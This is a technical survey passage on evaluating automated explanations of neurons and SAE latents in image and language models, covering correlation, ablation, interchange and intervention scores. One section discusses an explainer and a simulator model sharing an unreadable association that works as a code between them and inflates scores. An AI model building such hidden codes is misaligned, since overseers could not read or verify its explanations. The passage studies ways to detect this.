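EleutherAI had a model write ten sentences for each of 300 explanations of GPT-2 latents. For a significant fraction of the explanations, the sentences did not activate the latent. The explanations may have left out necessary context, or the model may have written poor sentences.

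Inputs generated from an explanation do not measure its recall, because they contain only what the explanation covers. Adding ordinary data as negative examples can introduce wrong labels. For example, if a researcher generates pictures of dogs and treats every picture in an existing dataset as a picture without a dog, any dog pictures in that dataset are mislabeled. Oikarinen and colleagues compare this problem to their missing-labels test. Studies of this kind often use metrics such as inverse AUC and MAD, which tolerate missing labels and therefore cannot detect an explanation that is too narrow.

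Huang and colleagues avoid this by measuring precision on generated sentences and recall on real text. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend such combinations. They also suggest having a separate model label all the inputs, whether real or generated.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling oversamples informative inputs, then corrects for this by giving them less weight in the average. An input that is 50 times as likely to be sampled as it would be under random-only sampling gets one-fiftieth of the weight. Top-and-random sampling leaves out this correction.

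*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the first version of *Beyond Top Activations*, applied the method to image models. Human raters decided which images fit an explanation. Having three raters label every image in the dataset would have cost about $600 for each neuron-explanation pair, so the researchers needed a small but informative sample.

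The images that affect the correlation score most are those with a large product of standardised values, so the researchers drew each image $x$ with a probability of roughly

$$q(x) \propto \big|\tilde a(x)\,\tilde s(x)\big|$$

where $\tilde a(x)$ is the standardised activation and $\tilde s(x)$ is a cheap guess at the raters' answer, also standardised. The guess came from SigLIP, the model that Oikarinen and Weng used as a simulator. A small constant gave every image some chance of entering the sample. With $N$ images in the dataset, each sampled image then received a weight of $1/(N q(x))$.

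The method needed about 30 times fewer labels than random-only sampling to reach the same error, both in a simulation with the dataset's own labels and in a small test with real raters. Sampling by activation alone also helped, but less.

These tests used the best-fitting class labels for neurons in ResNet-50 as explanations. An over-broad explanation of a neuron that rarely fires is a harder case. Suppose the neuron fires on 0.1% of inputs, and the explanation covers those plus another 0.1% that are false alarms. Even with perfect guesses, the formula would draw 99.6% of the sample from inputs on which the neuron fires and only 0.1% from the false alarms. A sample of 180 inputs would include a false alarm about 16% of the time, and without one the estimate would be close to 1 instead of the correct 0.71.

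The formula gives little weight to false alarms because the standardised activation of an inactive neuron is close to 0, which makes the product small. But false alarms lower the correlation mainly by increasing the standard deviation of the simulated activations, and researchers must estimate that standard deviation from the same sample.

A simpler design would work better for such neurons. A researcher could draw 90 inputs on which the neuron fires and 90 that a model that is cheap to run marks as fitting the explanation. The first group estimates recall and the second estimates precision, each with a standard error of about 0.05 when the true value is 0.5. The square-root rule combines the two estimates into an approximate correlation score. The model must mark nearly all the inputs that fit the explanation, because otherwise the second group would leave out some of the false alarms.

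### Inputs for an ablation score

The ablation score has the same problems. Suppose "don't stop" and other uses of "stop" each occur in 0.1% of excerpts, the neuron fires only on "don't stop", and the subject model is equally sensitive to the neuron everywhere. On a large body of text, the explanation "the word 'stop'" has an ablation score of about 0.5. On five top and five random excerpts it usually scores 1, because the sample usually contains no other uses of "stop", where a wrong prediction would change the model's output.

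Random-only sampling has the opposite weakness, because a small sample usually contains no firing and the score is then unstable.

Calibration also depends on the inputs. In a top-and-random sample, nearly every "stop" follows "don't", so the calibrated prediction for "stop" is the neuron's full activation of 10. On ordinary text, the best prediction would be 5. A researcher who calibrates on a top-and-random sample and scores on ordinary text would give the same explanation an ablation score of about 0 instead of 0.5.

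Mean ablation should use the neuron's average over the full dataset, not over the sample being scored. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 on 25 top images and 0 on 25 random ones, and its average over the full dataset is close to 0. Replacing its outputs with the full-dataset average gives a total squared error of about 2,500, while using the sample average of 5 gives 1,250. Predictions with a total squared error of 500 would then score 0.80 with the full-dataset average and 0.60 with the sample average.

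Weighting also works for ablation scores, because the numerator and the denominator are both averages over inputs. A researcher can score five excerpts with "don't stop" and five with other uses of "stop", and multiply each change in output by how common that kind of excerpt is. If the two kinds are equally common, the score is 0.5. If the other uses are nine times as common, the calibrated prediction falls from 5 to 1 and the score falls to 0.1. The calibration has to use the same weights, because if the prediction stayed at 5 for every "stop", the score would be −1.5.

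## Explanations that predict well without being faithful

A larger random sample gives researchers a better chance of finding counterexamples. It helps less when an explanation is wrong about the neuron but still lets the simulator predict well on almost all ordinary inputs.

Ablation scoring shares this weakness because it uses the same simulated activations on the same inputs. It can only change how much each prediction error counts, so neither score penalizes a false explanation that causes no errors in the sample.

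### Cues that accompany the real trigger

Huang and colleagues audited the high-scoring explanation "days of the week" and found that the neuron also fired consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after the word "on". It failed to fire on a day only when no "on" came before it, as when "Thursday" began a sentence. The explanation left out the preposition, which was apparently part of what made the neuron fire. The preposition wasn't always necessary, though, because the neuron also fired on "every Wednesday evening".

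The explanation "days of the week" can predict a neuron well without being faithful to it, because days often follow "on" in ordinary prose. Suppose a neuron fires on any name that follows "on". In a collection of news articles, 90% of the days follow "on", and 90% of the names after "on" are days. The explanation then has a precision and a recall of 0.9, and by the square-root rule its correlation score is about 0.90. In a collection of work calendars, where only 10% of the days follow "on", the precision falls to 0.1. If the recall stays at 0.9, the score falls to about 0.30. Scoring the explanation on more news articles would only make the estimate of 0.90 more exact. OpenAI warned about this kind of failure when it said that high-scoring explanations might do badly on unfamiliar text.

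An ablation score on the news articles would not reveal the mistake. If the subject model were equally sensitive everywhere, the score would be about 0.81 on the articles and 0.09 on the calendars. The correlation and ablation scores both fall when the text changes, so the new text exposes the mistake whichever score is used.

Researchers can also write inputs that separate the two cues. Huang and colleagues tested the explanation "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" with pairs of sentences that differ in a single word, such as a pandemic's "negligible" or "drastic" impact on the economy. The neuron's activations had a similar distribution on both sets of sentences, so it apparently responds to words for the size of a change, whether large or small. The team inspected 100 explanations that missed some of their neuron's firing, and in at least six cases the neuron fired on the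 opposite of what the explanation described. Most of the missed firing had no clear relation to the explanation.

For images, Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, a system in which a language model runs its own experiments on a neuron. It can edit a picture and measure how the activation changes. If a neuron explained as "husky" stopped firing when the snow was removed from a picture of a husky, that would be evidence against the explanation.

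All such tests require somebody to suspect the right cue. OpenAI raised the scores by having GPT-4 propose possible counterexamples and revise its explanations after seeing the neuron's activations on them. But a model that left out the preposition when it wrote "days of the week" may also fail to propose counterexamples that test for it. Scoring the explanation again on a different kind of text requires no such guess, although a drop in the score does not identify the missing cue.

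### Descriptions of the strongest activations only

Many explainers use only the inputs on which the neuron fires most strongly. Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of a neuron's effect those inputs account for. They zeroed the activation of one ResNet-50 neuron at a time and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. They expressed each change as a share of the network's total, averaged the two, and added up the absolute values, starting with the images that activated the neuron most. The table gives averages over all neurons. The last column is the share of the effect divided by the share of images.

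| Most strongly activating images | Share of all images | Share of the neuron's effect | Effect per image, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% | 8.6 |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 7.6 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10% | 5.1 |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31% | 3.1 |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77% | 1.5 |

MILAN uses the top 15 images to write an explanation, and CLIP-Dissect uses the top 100. Each of those images has several times the effect of an average one, but there are too few of them to account for much of the total effect. The effect is more concentrated in later layers, with the top 10% of images accounting for 12% of it in the first layer and 39% in the last group of layers.

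These shares depend on the baseline, which here is zero ablation. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on 1% of images and 1 on all the others, and the effect of ablating it is proportional to the change in its activation. With zero ablation, the top 1% of images account for only 5% of the effect, because the ablation also removes the constant background of 1 from every other image. Mean ablation instead sets the activation to its mean, 1.04, on every image, and the top 1% then account for 50%. Part of the effect that Oikarinen and Weng found at weaker activations may come from such a background, which an explanation does not need to predict.

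The examples of individual neurons are better evidence that weaker activations carry information of their own. Neuron 136 in the last group of layers fires most strongly on snow and skiing, but at lower strengths it fires on dogs and similar animals. The earlier methods described the snow but not the dogs. Neuron 140 is more uniform and fires on birds at all strengths, although the types of bird differ with the strength.

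A description of the top activations can still get a high correlation score if those activations account for most of the variance. Suppose a neuron activates at 10 on 0.1% of images, all of snow, and at 2 on another 1%, all of dogs. The explanation "snow" covers only one in eleven of the images that activate the neuron, but its correlation score is 0.85 even on an unlimited random sample.

In this case the ablation score depends on how researchers measure the change in output. With equal sensitivity and calibration by the closed formula, the score is about 0.72 if the measure grows with the square of the error, as the Jensen-Shannon divergence does for small errors. The score is only about 0.33 if the measure grows in proportion to the error, as the absolute change in loss does, because this gives more weight to the many small errors on dogs.

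If the weaker activations make up more of the variance, correlation scoring on random inputs is enough to reveal the omission. This may partly explain why MILAN and CLIP-Dissect got such low average scores. In language models, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) recomputed its scores on random excerpts to test whether an explanation of the top activations also fits the rest. The scores were significantly lower than with top-and-random sampling, though the SAE latents still scored higher than the other units in the comparison. Some of the drop may instead be because a small random sample contains few activations of a latent that rarely fires, which leaves little to correlate with.

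A more direct test is to leave out the strongest activations and compute the correlation again. Without the snow images, the explanation "snow" would have a correlation of about 0 with the neuron, and the researcher would know to look for a second pattern.

### Misunderstandings shared by the explainer and the simulator

Suppose the explainer and the simulator both mistake huskies for wolves, and a neuron fires on huskies. The explainer writes "wolf", and the simulator predicts strong activations on pictures of huskies. The predictions are right, so both scores are high, but a person reading the explanation will expect the neuron to fire on wolves. If the data contain few real wolves, few errors will reveal the confusion. The two models could also share an association that is meaningless to people, so that the explanation works as a code between them. Oikarinen and Weng give both possibilities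 as reasons for using different models in the two roles.

The better of Oikarinen and Weng's own methods used one version of SigLIP to choose the concepts in an explanation and a larger version as the simulator. To see how much the similarity between the two versions helped, they repeated the correlation scoring with a simulator from CLIP, an older family of models that also match images with text. The table gives the average scores for the same layer of ResNet-50.

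| Method | SigLIP as simulator | CLIP as simulator | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.079 | −14% |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.100 | −19% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.173 | −8% |
| Weighted concepts, labels | 0.292 | 0.255 | −13% |
| Weighted concepts, SigLIP | 0.377 | 0.296 | −22% |

Every score fell, probably because CLIP is a weaker simulator. The SigLIP-based method fell the most, and its lead over the label-based method shrank from 0.085 to 0.042. In a second network, ResNet-18, the lead shrank from 0.098 to 0.033. Oikarinen and Weng conclude that the related simulator had raised the SigLIP-based method's scores, but that the method is still the best of the five. If its score had fallen by 13%, as the label-based method's did, it would have been 0.328 instead of 0.296, so the shared background accounts for a modest part of the original score.

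The new simulator is not neutral either, because it belongs to the same family as CLIP, which CLIP-Dissect uses to write its explanations. CLIP-Dissect's score fell the least, as expected if a method benefits from a simulator of its own family. However, Network Dissection's 19% drop shows that scores can fall a long way for other reasons.

Oikarinen and Weng also tried CLIP as the explainer with SigLIP as the simulator, which scored 0.324. A run with CLIP in both roles would help separate the effect of using related models from the effect of using weaker ones. If relatedness had no effect, and the losses from a weaker explainer and a weaker simulator multiplied, that run should score about 0.25. A much higher score would be further evidence that using related models raises the score.

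A correct explanation can also score poorly because the simulator does not associate its words with the right images. For example, some of the label-based explanations contain rare words such as "leporid", a category that includes rabbits.

An ablation score with the same simulator would be just as inflated. Oikarinen and Weng changed the simulator only for correlation scoring, so all their ablation scores come from the SigLIP simulator. With the CLIP simulator, the SigLIP-based method's ablation score advantage over the label-based method would shrink from 68% to about 35%, by the quadratic rule for low correlations.

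According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 both to write explanations and to predict activations from them, and were concerned that the explanations might predict activations in ways people could not interpret. They checked whether people preferred the explanations that scored well, and found that they did. This makes it unlikely that the explanations widely relied on a code that people could not read. But asking people which explanation they prefer is a weaker test than asking them to predict activations from it. Someone might prefer "wolf" to a clumsier explanation without noticing that the neuron fires on huskies, and a preference that holds on average does not rule out a shared misunderstanding about one neuron.

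Some researchers use different models as explainer and simulator. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a post on the Alignment Forum, used GPT-4 as the explainer and GPT-3.5 as the simulator, though both are OpenAI models and may share some misunderstandings. Other researchers still use one model for both. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o mini described each of 100 neurons and then used its own descriptions to sort 20 new excerpts by whether the neuron fires on them. The accuracy was 87% for a language model designed to have few active neurons and 67% for an ordinary model of the same width. A shared code could have raised both figures, but it is a less likely explanation of the gap between them, since it would have to work much better for one model's neurons than for the other's.

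The best test is to have people predict the activations from the explanation. The crowdsourced method of Oikarinen and colleagues comes close, because raters judge inputs from the whole range of activations instead of only the strongest. A test that needs no human raters is to have a third model paraphrase the explanation before the simulator uses it. Paraphrasing should preserve a meaning that people share but would probably break a code that depends on particular words. It would also preserve the wolf mistake, so researchers would still need an unrelated simulator or human raters to detect that mistake.

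### Vague wording

Huang and colleagues list several explanations from the 2023 OpenAI study that a careful reader could take in more than one way:

- "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" could include question marks or exclude them.
- "references to geographical locations, particularly related to Shanghai" leaves open whether the neuron fires on Paris.
- "mentions of pizza and related food items" could mean other Italian dishes, the ingredients of pizza, or both.
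- "words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'" could mean words that begin with those two letters, or words with any negative prefix, such as "un" or "in".

More than 30% of the explanations for the study's 307,200 neurons, or over 92,000, contain the phrase "related to". Atkinson and Feucht describe many of the best-performing explanations as extremely vague.

A vague explanation can score well if the simulator predicts middle values for the doubtful cases. Suppose a text of 2,000 tokens contains 90 full stops and 10 question marks. One neuron activates at 10 on the full stops only, and another activates at 10 on both. Given the explanation "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", the simulator predicts 10 on full stops and 5 on question marks. The table gives the correlation scores for this explanation and two clear ones.

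| Explanation | Neuron that fires on full stops only | Neuron that fires on both |
|---|---|---|
| full stops | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| all sentence-ending punctuation | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The vague explanation scores 0.99 on both neurons, although the neurons behave differently on every question mark. A reader who sees the explanation and its score cannot tell which neuron it describes. The clear explanations make more definite predictions, so their scores drop more when they are wrong.

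A larger random sample would not change these numbers. If the subject model were equally sensitive to the neuron on question marks and on full stops, the ablation score would be about 0.97 for both neurons. The score would be lower only if the model were much more sensitive to the neuron on question marks.

Researchers can test a vague explanation by splitting it into specific versions and scoring each one. In the example, "full stops" and "all sentence-ending punctuation" would have different scores on each neuron, and the higher-scoring version could replace the original. Researchers can also ask several people to mark which inputs the explanation covers. If they disagree, no single score applies to all of their readings.

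In the audit by Huang and colleagues, explanations about the form of words, such as their spelling, had an average precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. This may be partly because form leaves less room for interpretation, and partly because neurons that respond to form may be simpler to describe. The audit left out ambiguous test sentences, so its figures may be too favourable to vague explanations.

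Huang and colleagues consider a restricted form of English with fixed meanings as a remedy. They note that readers would need training to understand it, which removes much of the appeal of ordinary language, and suggest that an existing formalism such as a programming language might be better. A short program could specify "words that begin with 'an'" exactly, but it is harder to see how one would express "phrases related to community".

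### Tokens without their context

Some neurons fire on a particular token only in certain contexts, and an explanation may name the token but leave out the context. For example, "the word 'stop'" is an incomplete explanation of the "don't stop" neuron.

The token-lookup table that Bills and colleagues used as a baseline helps to measure how well an explanation can score from tokens alone. A table of the neuron's average activation on each token has the lowest squared error of any predictor that ignores context. If a neuron fires only on a share $f$ of one rare token's occurrences, always at the same strength, then by the square-root rule the table and an explanation that names only the token both have a correlation score of about $\sqrt{f}$. A large random sample would confirm that score.

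Comparing an explanation's score with the table's is therefore more informative than looking at the explanation's score alone. An explanation that scores 0.8 is unimpressive if the table also scores 0.8, but one that scores 0.5 may have captured a real effect of context if the table scores only 0.1. Atkinson and Feucht mention a second baseline, in which GPT-4 writes an explanation from the table's highest entries without seeing any surrounding text. Bills and colleagues credit co-author Dan Mossing with finding many nontrivial neurons by comparing explanations with the table, including some that respond to similes.

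The effect of tokens can also be removed from the score itself. A researcher subtracts from each real activation the neuron's average on that token, does the same with the simulated activations, and correlates what remains. Consider a text with four uses of "stop" in which the neuron fires on the two that follow "don't":

| Explanation | Ordinary correlation | Correlation with token averages removed |
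|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "stop" after "please don't" | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| the word "stop" | 0.70 | none, because the predictions do not vary |

Removing the token averages breaks the tie between the last two explanations, and only the explanations that mention context still have a score. The method needs text where the relevant tokens occur many times, because an average over one or two occurrences is unreliable.

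Ablation scoring would heavily penalise an explanation for omitting the context only if the subject model were especially sensitive on the occurrences where the neuron does not fire.

### High scores in untrained networks

If a unit fires on a particular token in every context, naming that token is a perfectly faithful explanation of the unit. But a high score for such an explanation is not evidence that the network has learned something interesting. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by explaining units in untrained networks in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

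They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they compared the trained model with three kinds of random network:

- the same model as it was before training;
- a model with every weight replaced by random noise, with the mean and variance of each original weight matrix preserved;
- a model randomised in the same way except for the layers that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens.

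As a control, they ran the trained model on noise, with a new random vector for every occurrence of a token. They trained sparse autoencoders on each version and sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B wrote the explanations and scored them by judging whether the right tokens were marked in an excerpt. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest models, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. An earlier Anthropic study of one-layer models also found that scores separated trained from random networks, and a study of chess-playing models found much more meaningful structure in the trained ones. The overlap therefore appears in the larger language models that researchers usually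 want to explain, but does not occur in every model.

Heap and colleagues then measured how widely each latent's activation spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers respond to more abstract patterns. In the random networks, the latents tended to fire on one or a few tokens and did not become more complex in later layers. The scores did not reflect this difference because an explanation such as "the word 'stop'" is easy to write and apply.

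Random weights can preserve such simple patterns. Suppose a layer's activations are $x = Dz$, where each column of $D$ is the direction for one concept or token and most entries of $z$ are 0. A random weight matrix $W$ turns this into

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The same few entries of $z$ are active and only their directions have changed, so a sparse autoencoder can find them again. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect is more important. The control, in which a token has a different vector each time it occurs, fits either account because the token's identity is lost before the first layer, leaving little to explain.

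Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score is not enough to show that sparse autoencoders have learned something from a trained model. They do not claim that the autoencoders learn nothing. They recommend random networks as a routine baseline. Their evidence bears only indirectly on correlation scoring, because they used a related score that takes less compute. Correlation scores would probably be high too, by the token-lookup argument, since a simulator can easily predict a latent that fires on one token.

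An ablation score would not necessarily distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that a measure based on the model's loss makes no sense in a random network, whose predictions are very poor with or without the change. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this problem because it compares the network's changed output with its original output. An accurate explanation of a latent in a random network would preserve the original output and could get a high ablation score, even though that output is useless.

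## Testing what a neuron does to the output

The correlation and ablation scores can't show whether the full-stop neuron helps the model predict a capital letter or count sentences. If the simulator predicts the neuron's activations perfectly, both scores are 1 in either case, because the simulated activations are identical to the real ones and replacing them changes nothing, however later layers use them.

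An explanation can make false claims about a neuron's effect on the output without lowering either score. If the explainer wrote "fires on full stops and promotes the names of animals", the simulator could still predict the right activations, and both scores would stay at 1. The denominator of the ablation score indicates how much the neuron affects the output on the sampled text, but not which words it makes more or less likely.

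### Information that a network encodes and information that it uses

A network encodes a piece of information if someone could read it off the activations. It uses the information if changing those activations changes the output accordingly. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested whether the neurons that best encode a piece of information are also the ones the network uses. They worked mainly with multilingual BERT, a language model that represents each word with 768 neurons at each layer.

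To find neurons that encode a property such as tense, researchers commonly train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a word's tense from the activations. They then rank the neurons by how much they help the probe. Antverg and Belinkov compared two such rankings with a simpler one that needs no probe. It ranks neurons by the difference between their average activation on past-tense words and their average on present-tense words, largest first.

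The simple ranking usually came last when the task was to predict the attribute from the top neurons. Antverg and Belinkov then moved the activations of the top neurons from the average for one tense towards the average for the other, and looked at the word the model predicted. They counted a success if only the attribute changed, as when "makes" becomes "made". On this test the simple ranking usually came first. For singular and plural in Spanish, changing the simple ranking's top 80 neurons in layer 12 succeeded for 40% of predictions, while changing the top 140 from a probe-based ranking succeeded for only 16%.

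Setting activations to zero revealed much less than moving them. For grammatical gender in Spanish, moving the activations of 50 neurons in layer 2 produced the right word in the wrong gender 37% of the time, while zeroing the same neurons never did. In most settings, about 400 of the layer's 768 neurons could be set to zero without increasing errors. A small change after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a network does not use a neuron.

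However, these interventions moved the highest-ranked neurons by up to eight times the difference between the two averages, which probably took many activations far outside their normal range. The results show that the later layers can respond to the information in these neurons, but it is less certain how much they rely on it in ordinary text.

### Swapping an activation between two prompts

Huang and colleagues use a more natural intervention, because the activation they insert is one that the network itself produced on another input. They call it an interchange intervention. Suppose that a neuron in GPT-2 XL has the explanation "years", and that the model always completes "The year after Y is" correctly. The test has three steps:

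1. Run the model on a source prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation on "2000".
2. Run the model on a base prompt, "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation on "2023" with the recorded one. Everything else runs as usual.
3. Check the answer. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

If the answer is still 2024, the swap does not show that the neuron carries the year. An answer such as 1987 or "the" also counts as a failure, because the explanation implies one particular change. This is the main difference from ablation, where researchers measure how much the output changes but do not predict what the new output should be.

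Let $b$ be the base prompt, $s$ the source prompt and $z$ the neuron's activation on the source prompt. Let $M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)$ be the model's run on $b$ with $z$ in place of the activation of neuron $a$, and let $\tau$ pick out the answer from a run. The explanation passes on this pair of prompts if

$$\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

The interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of pairs that pass. Huang and colleagues used 256 pairs per task, built from at least 30 different words or phrases. In the first 24 layers, they swapped activations on the word in question, such as the year. In the later layers, they swapped them on the last token of the prompt, because by then the model has usually moved the relevant information there.

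The year prompt illustrates the method. For the experiment, Huang and colleagues chose six concepts that cover about 27% of the explanations from the 2023 OpenAI study and wrote two tasks for each concept.

| Concept | Share of explanations | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| numbers | 13% | convert miles to kilometres | say which of two years is later |
| verbs | 9% | choose the right tense | continue a list of verbs with or without objects |
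| locations | 4% | name a country's capital | name the city where a landmark stands |
| names of people | 1% | choose "he" or "she" | name the place a politician governed |
| time expressions | 0.3% | choose the tense that fits "last night" | name the next day of the week |
| plural endings | 0.1% | choose "was" or "were" | choose the right pronoun |

Using two tasks is better than using one because neurons with the same vague explanation can have different roles. Two neurons might both be explained as "numerical values" even though one detects a number and the other helps to compare two numbers.

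### Explanations against random choice

Huang and colleagues swapped from 1% to 100% of the available neurons, choosing them in three ways. The first method ranked neurons by the score of their GPT-4 explanation for the concept. The second chose neurons at random. The third, token-activation correlation, chose neurons that had high activations on the concept's words in the test prompts and low activations on the other words.

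On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations did about as well as randomly chosen ones, and both did far worse than neurons chosen by token-activation correlation. The only exception was explanations about numbers, which beat random choice but still did much worse than the correlation method. Someone who wanted to edit how the model handles verbs, for instance, would have gained little by using the explanations to choose which neurons to change.

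The correlation method had an advantage because it used activations on the test prompts themselves. But its success also shows that firing on a concept's words can be a useful guide to a neuron's role, since the method selects neurons only by when they fire and those neurons affect the answers. The GPT-4 explanations may have failed largely because they were often wrong about when the neurons fire, as their low precision and recall suggest. Huang and colleagues call the finding unsurprising for that reason.

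For the rarest concepts, the comparison with random choice barely tests the explanations. Only 0.1% of the explanations mention plural endings, while the smallest group contained 1% of the neurons. If the relevant neurons were spread evenly over the layers, at least nine-tenths of the neurons in every group had explanations about something else. This does not account for the results for verbs and locations, which had enough relevant explanations to fill the smallest groups.

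### When one neuron is too small a unit

Swapping all the neurons affected the answers on every task, although in the middle and later layers this required swapping several consecutive layers at once. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest token-activation correlation (1,280 of 6,400) accounted for 80% of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

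A swap can therefore fail either because the explanation is wrong or because it is right about a neuron that carries only a small part of the information. Suppose 100 neurons together carry the year and contribute equally to the log odds of 2024 against 2001, which are +10 on the base prompt and −10 on the source prompt. Swapping one neuron lowers the log odds from 10 to 9.8, so the answer stays 2024. A test on any one of these neurons would therefore have an accuracy of 0, even though "years" is a correct explanation of each. The answer changes only after more than 50 of them are swapped.

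Measuring the log odds instead of the final answer would solve this problem. The change of 0.2 is 1% of the difference between the prompts, which is the neuron's share. A researcher could compare this change with the change from swapping random neurons to see whether it is larger than expected by chance.

The choice of task also limits the conclusion. Huang and colleagues treat success on one task as strong evidence for an explanation, but each failure only reduces confidence in it, because the neuron might matter in a task that nobody has tried. They suspect that single neurons are the wrong unit for studying effects, because networks can spread a concept over many neurons and use one neuron for several concepts. SAE latents are an attempt to find better units, and much of the later work on effects uses them.

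### Intervention scoring

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduces a score for explanations of what a latent does to the output. One example is a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. Like EleutherAI's latent for female pronouns, it has no description in terms of its inputs that is as simple as the one in terms of its output.

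The explainer therefore works from the latent's effects on the output. It receives ten prompts, each cut off at the first token on which the latent fires, and the next tokens that become more likely when the researchers strengthen the latent. If those tokens are "one", "10" and "4", a good explanation is "numbers".

To score the explanation, the subject model continues 30 other prompts by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the latent strengthened. A separate language model, the scorer, then reads each continuation and assigns a probability to the statement that the passage contains an amplified amount of, say, "numbers". With $z$ as the explanation, $i$ as a continuation with the intervention and $g$ as a normal one, the intervention score is

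$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(z \mid g)\big]$$

If the scorer gave the explanation a probability of 0.02 after every altered continuation and 0.005 after every normal one, the score would be $\ln 4$, or 1.39. An explanation unrelated to the effect would score about 0.

The intervention has to be equally strong for all latents, because a strong enough intervention can make a model repeat one word whatever the prompt, and that effect is very easy to describe. The researchers define strength as the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the altered next-token probabilities depart from the normal ones. They adjust the intervention on each latent until the divergence is within about 10% of the same target value.

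In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, explanations of SAE latents scored higher than both explanations of latents from a random autoencoder and the same SAE explanations after shuffling. Scores were low throughout the early layers and higher in later ones, which are closer to the output.

The study also compared intervention scores with a score that is related to the correlation score but takes less compute, in which a model judges whether the right tokens are marked. Across latents, the two scores had a slight negative correlation. On average, latents that were hard to explain by their inputs were somewhat easier to explain by their effects. Each latent had one explanation written from its inputs and another written from its effects, so this result does not mean that an accurate explanation of the inputs tends to be wrong about the output.

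Intervention scoring and ablation scoring both change activations inside the subject model. In ablation scoring, the explanation determines the inserted activations, and the best result is an unchanged output. In intervention scoring, researchers choose a change in activation that should alter the output, and the explanation has to describe how the output changes. The explanation "this latent promotes female pronouns" would probably get a poor ablation score but could get a high intervention score.

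The intervention is somewhat unrealistic because the researchers strengthen the latent on every token of the continuation, including tokens where it would normally be inactive. A high score is evidence of what the latent can do when strengthened this way, but its ordinary contribution may be smaller or depend on the context.

### Explanations written from effects

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) compares the usual way to write such explanations, which uses the most strongly activating inputs, with two methods that need little compute. Both rely on the fact that a neuron or latent adds a fixed direction $v$, multiplied by its activation, to the model's internal state.

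The first method, VocabProj, applies the model's final step directly to that direction:

$$w = W_U \, \text{LayerNorm}(v)$$

LayerNorm is the final rescaling, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns an internal state into a score for every possible next token. The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores in $w$ and the 50 with the lowest. This takes a single matrix multiplication, but it skips all the layers between the unit and the output, which may be why it works worse in early layers. The second method, TokenChange, runs those layers while raising the unit's activation in 32 short random prompts, then lists the 20 tokens whose scores rise most and the 20 whose scores fall most.

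Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tested every explanation in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the explanation passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the subject model generated text with the unit amplified, and with each of two random units amplified. A judge model had to pick the text that fitted the explanation, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

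Explanations written from inputs usually did better on the input test, and those written from effects usually did better on the output test, often by 15 to 30 percentage points. For neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, the study also included explanations from a pipeline that writes several candidates and keeps the one with the best correlation score. These passed the input test for 89.8% of neurons, compared with 85.6% for the ordinary method, and no other method did better. But they did worse than the effect-based explanations on the output test. Selecting for a high correlation score seems to improve the description of when a neuron fires, but not to make up for missing information about its effect.

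Using both kinds of evidence gave the best overall results. For example, one unit fires on text about business and financial competition and promotes words about war. Neither observation is an adequate explanation alone, but together they suggest a unit for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues examined 100 latents whose input-based and effect-based explanations had passed both tests. The two explanations were similar for 41% of the latents and had no clear relation for 13%. For 23%, they described different but complementary aspects, and for the other 23%, the effect-based explanation was a broader version of the input-based one.

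The output test is noisy, and even the best methods passed it for only about 66% of latents in the model's main stream of activations and 45% to 50% of units inside individual layers. Assuming the judge guessed whenever it didn't recognise the right text, it recognised the effect for about half of the main-stream latents and a quarter or less of the units inside layers. Explanations built from lists of tokens also cannot easily describe effects unrelated to particular words, such as tracking position in a text.

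For image inputs, *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) obtains explanations from effects more directly. The method gives a blank white image to a model that can describe pictures, adds a latent's direction to the model's internal representation of the image, and asks for a description. Since the image is blank, anything the model describes should come from the latent.

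### Latents that detect and latents that steer

The two kinds of explanation differ partly because many latents seem to specialise. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives latents in two Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score. Both use the 20 tokens that a latent promotes most, calculated as in VocabProj. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are among these 20. The output score measures how much more likely amplifying the latent makes these 20 tokens.

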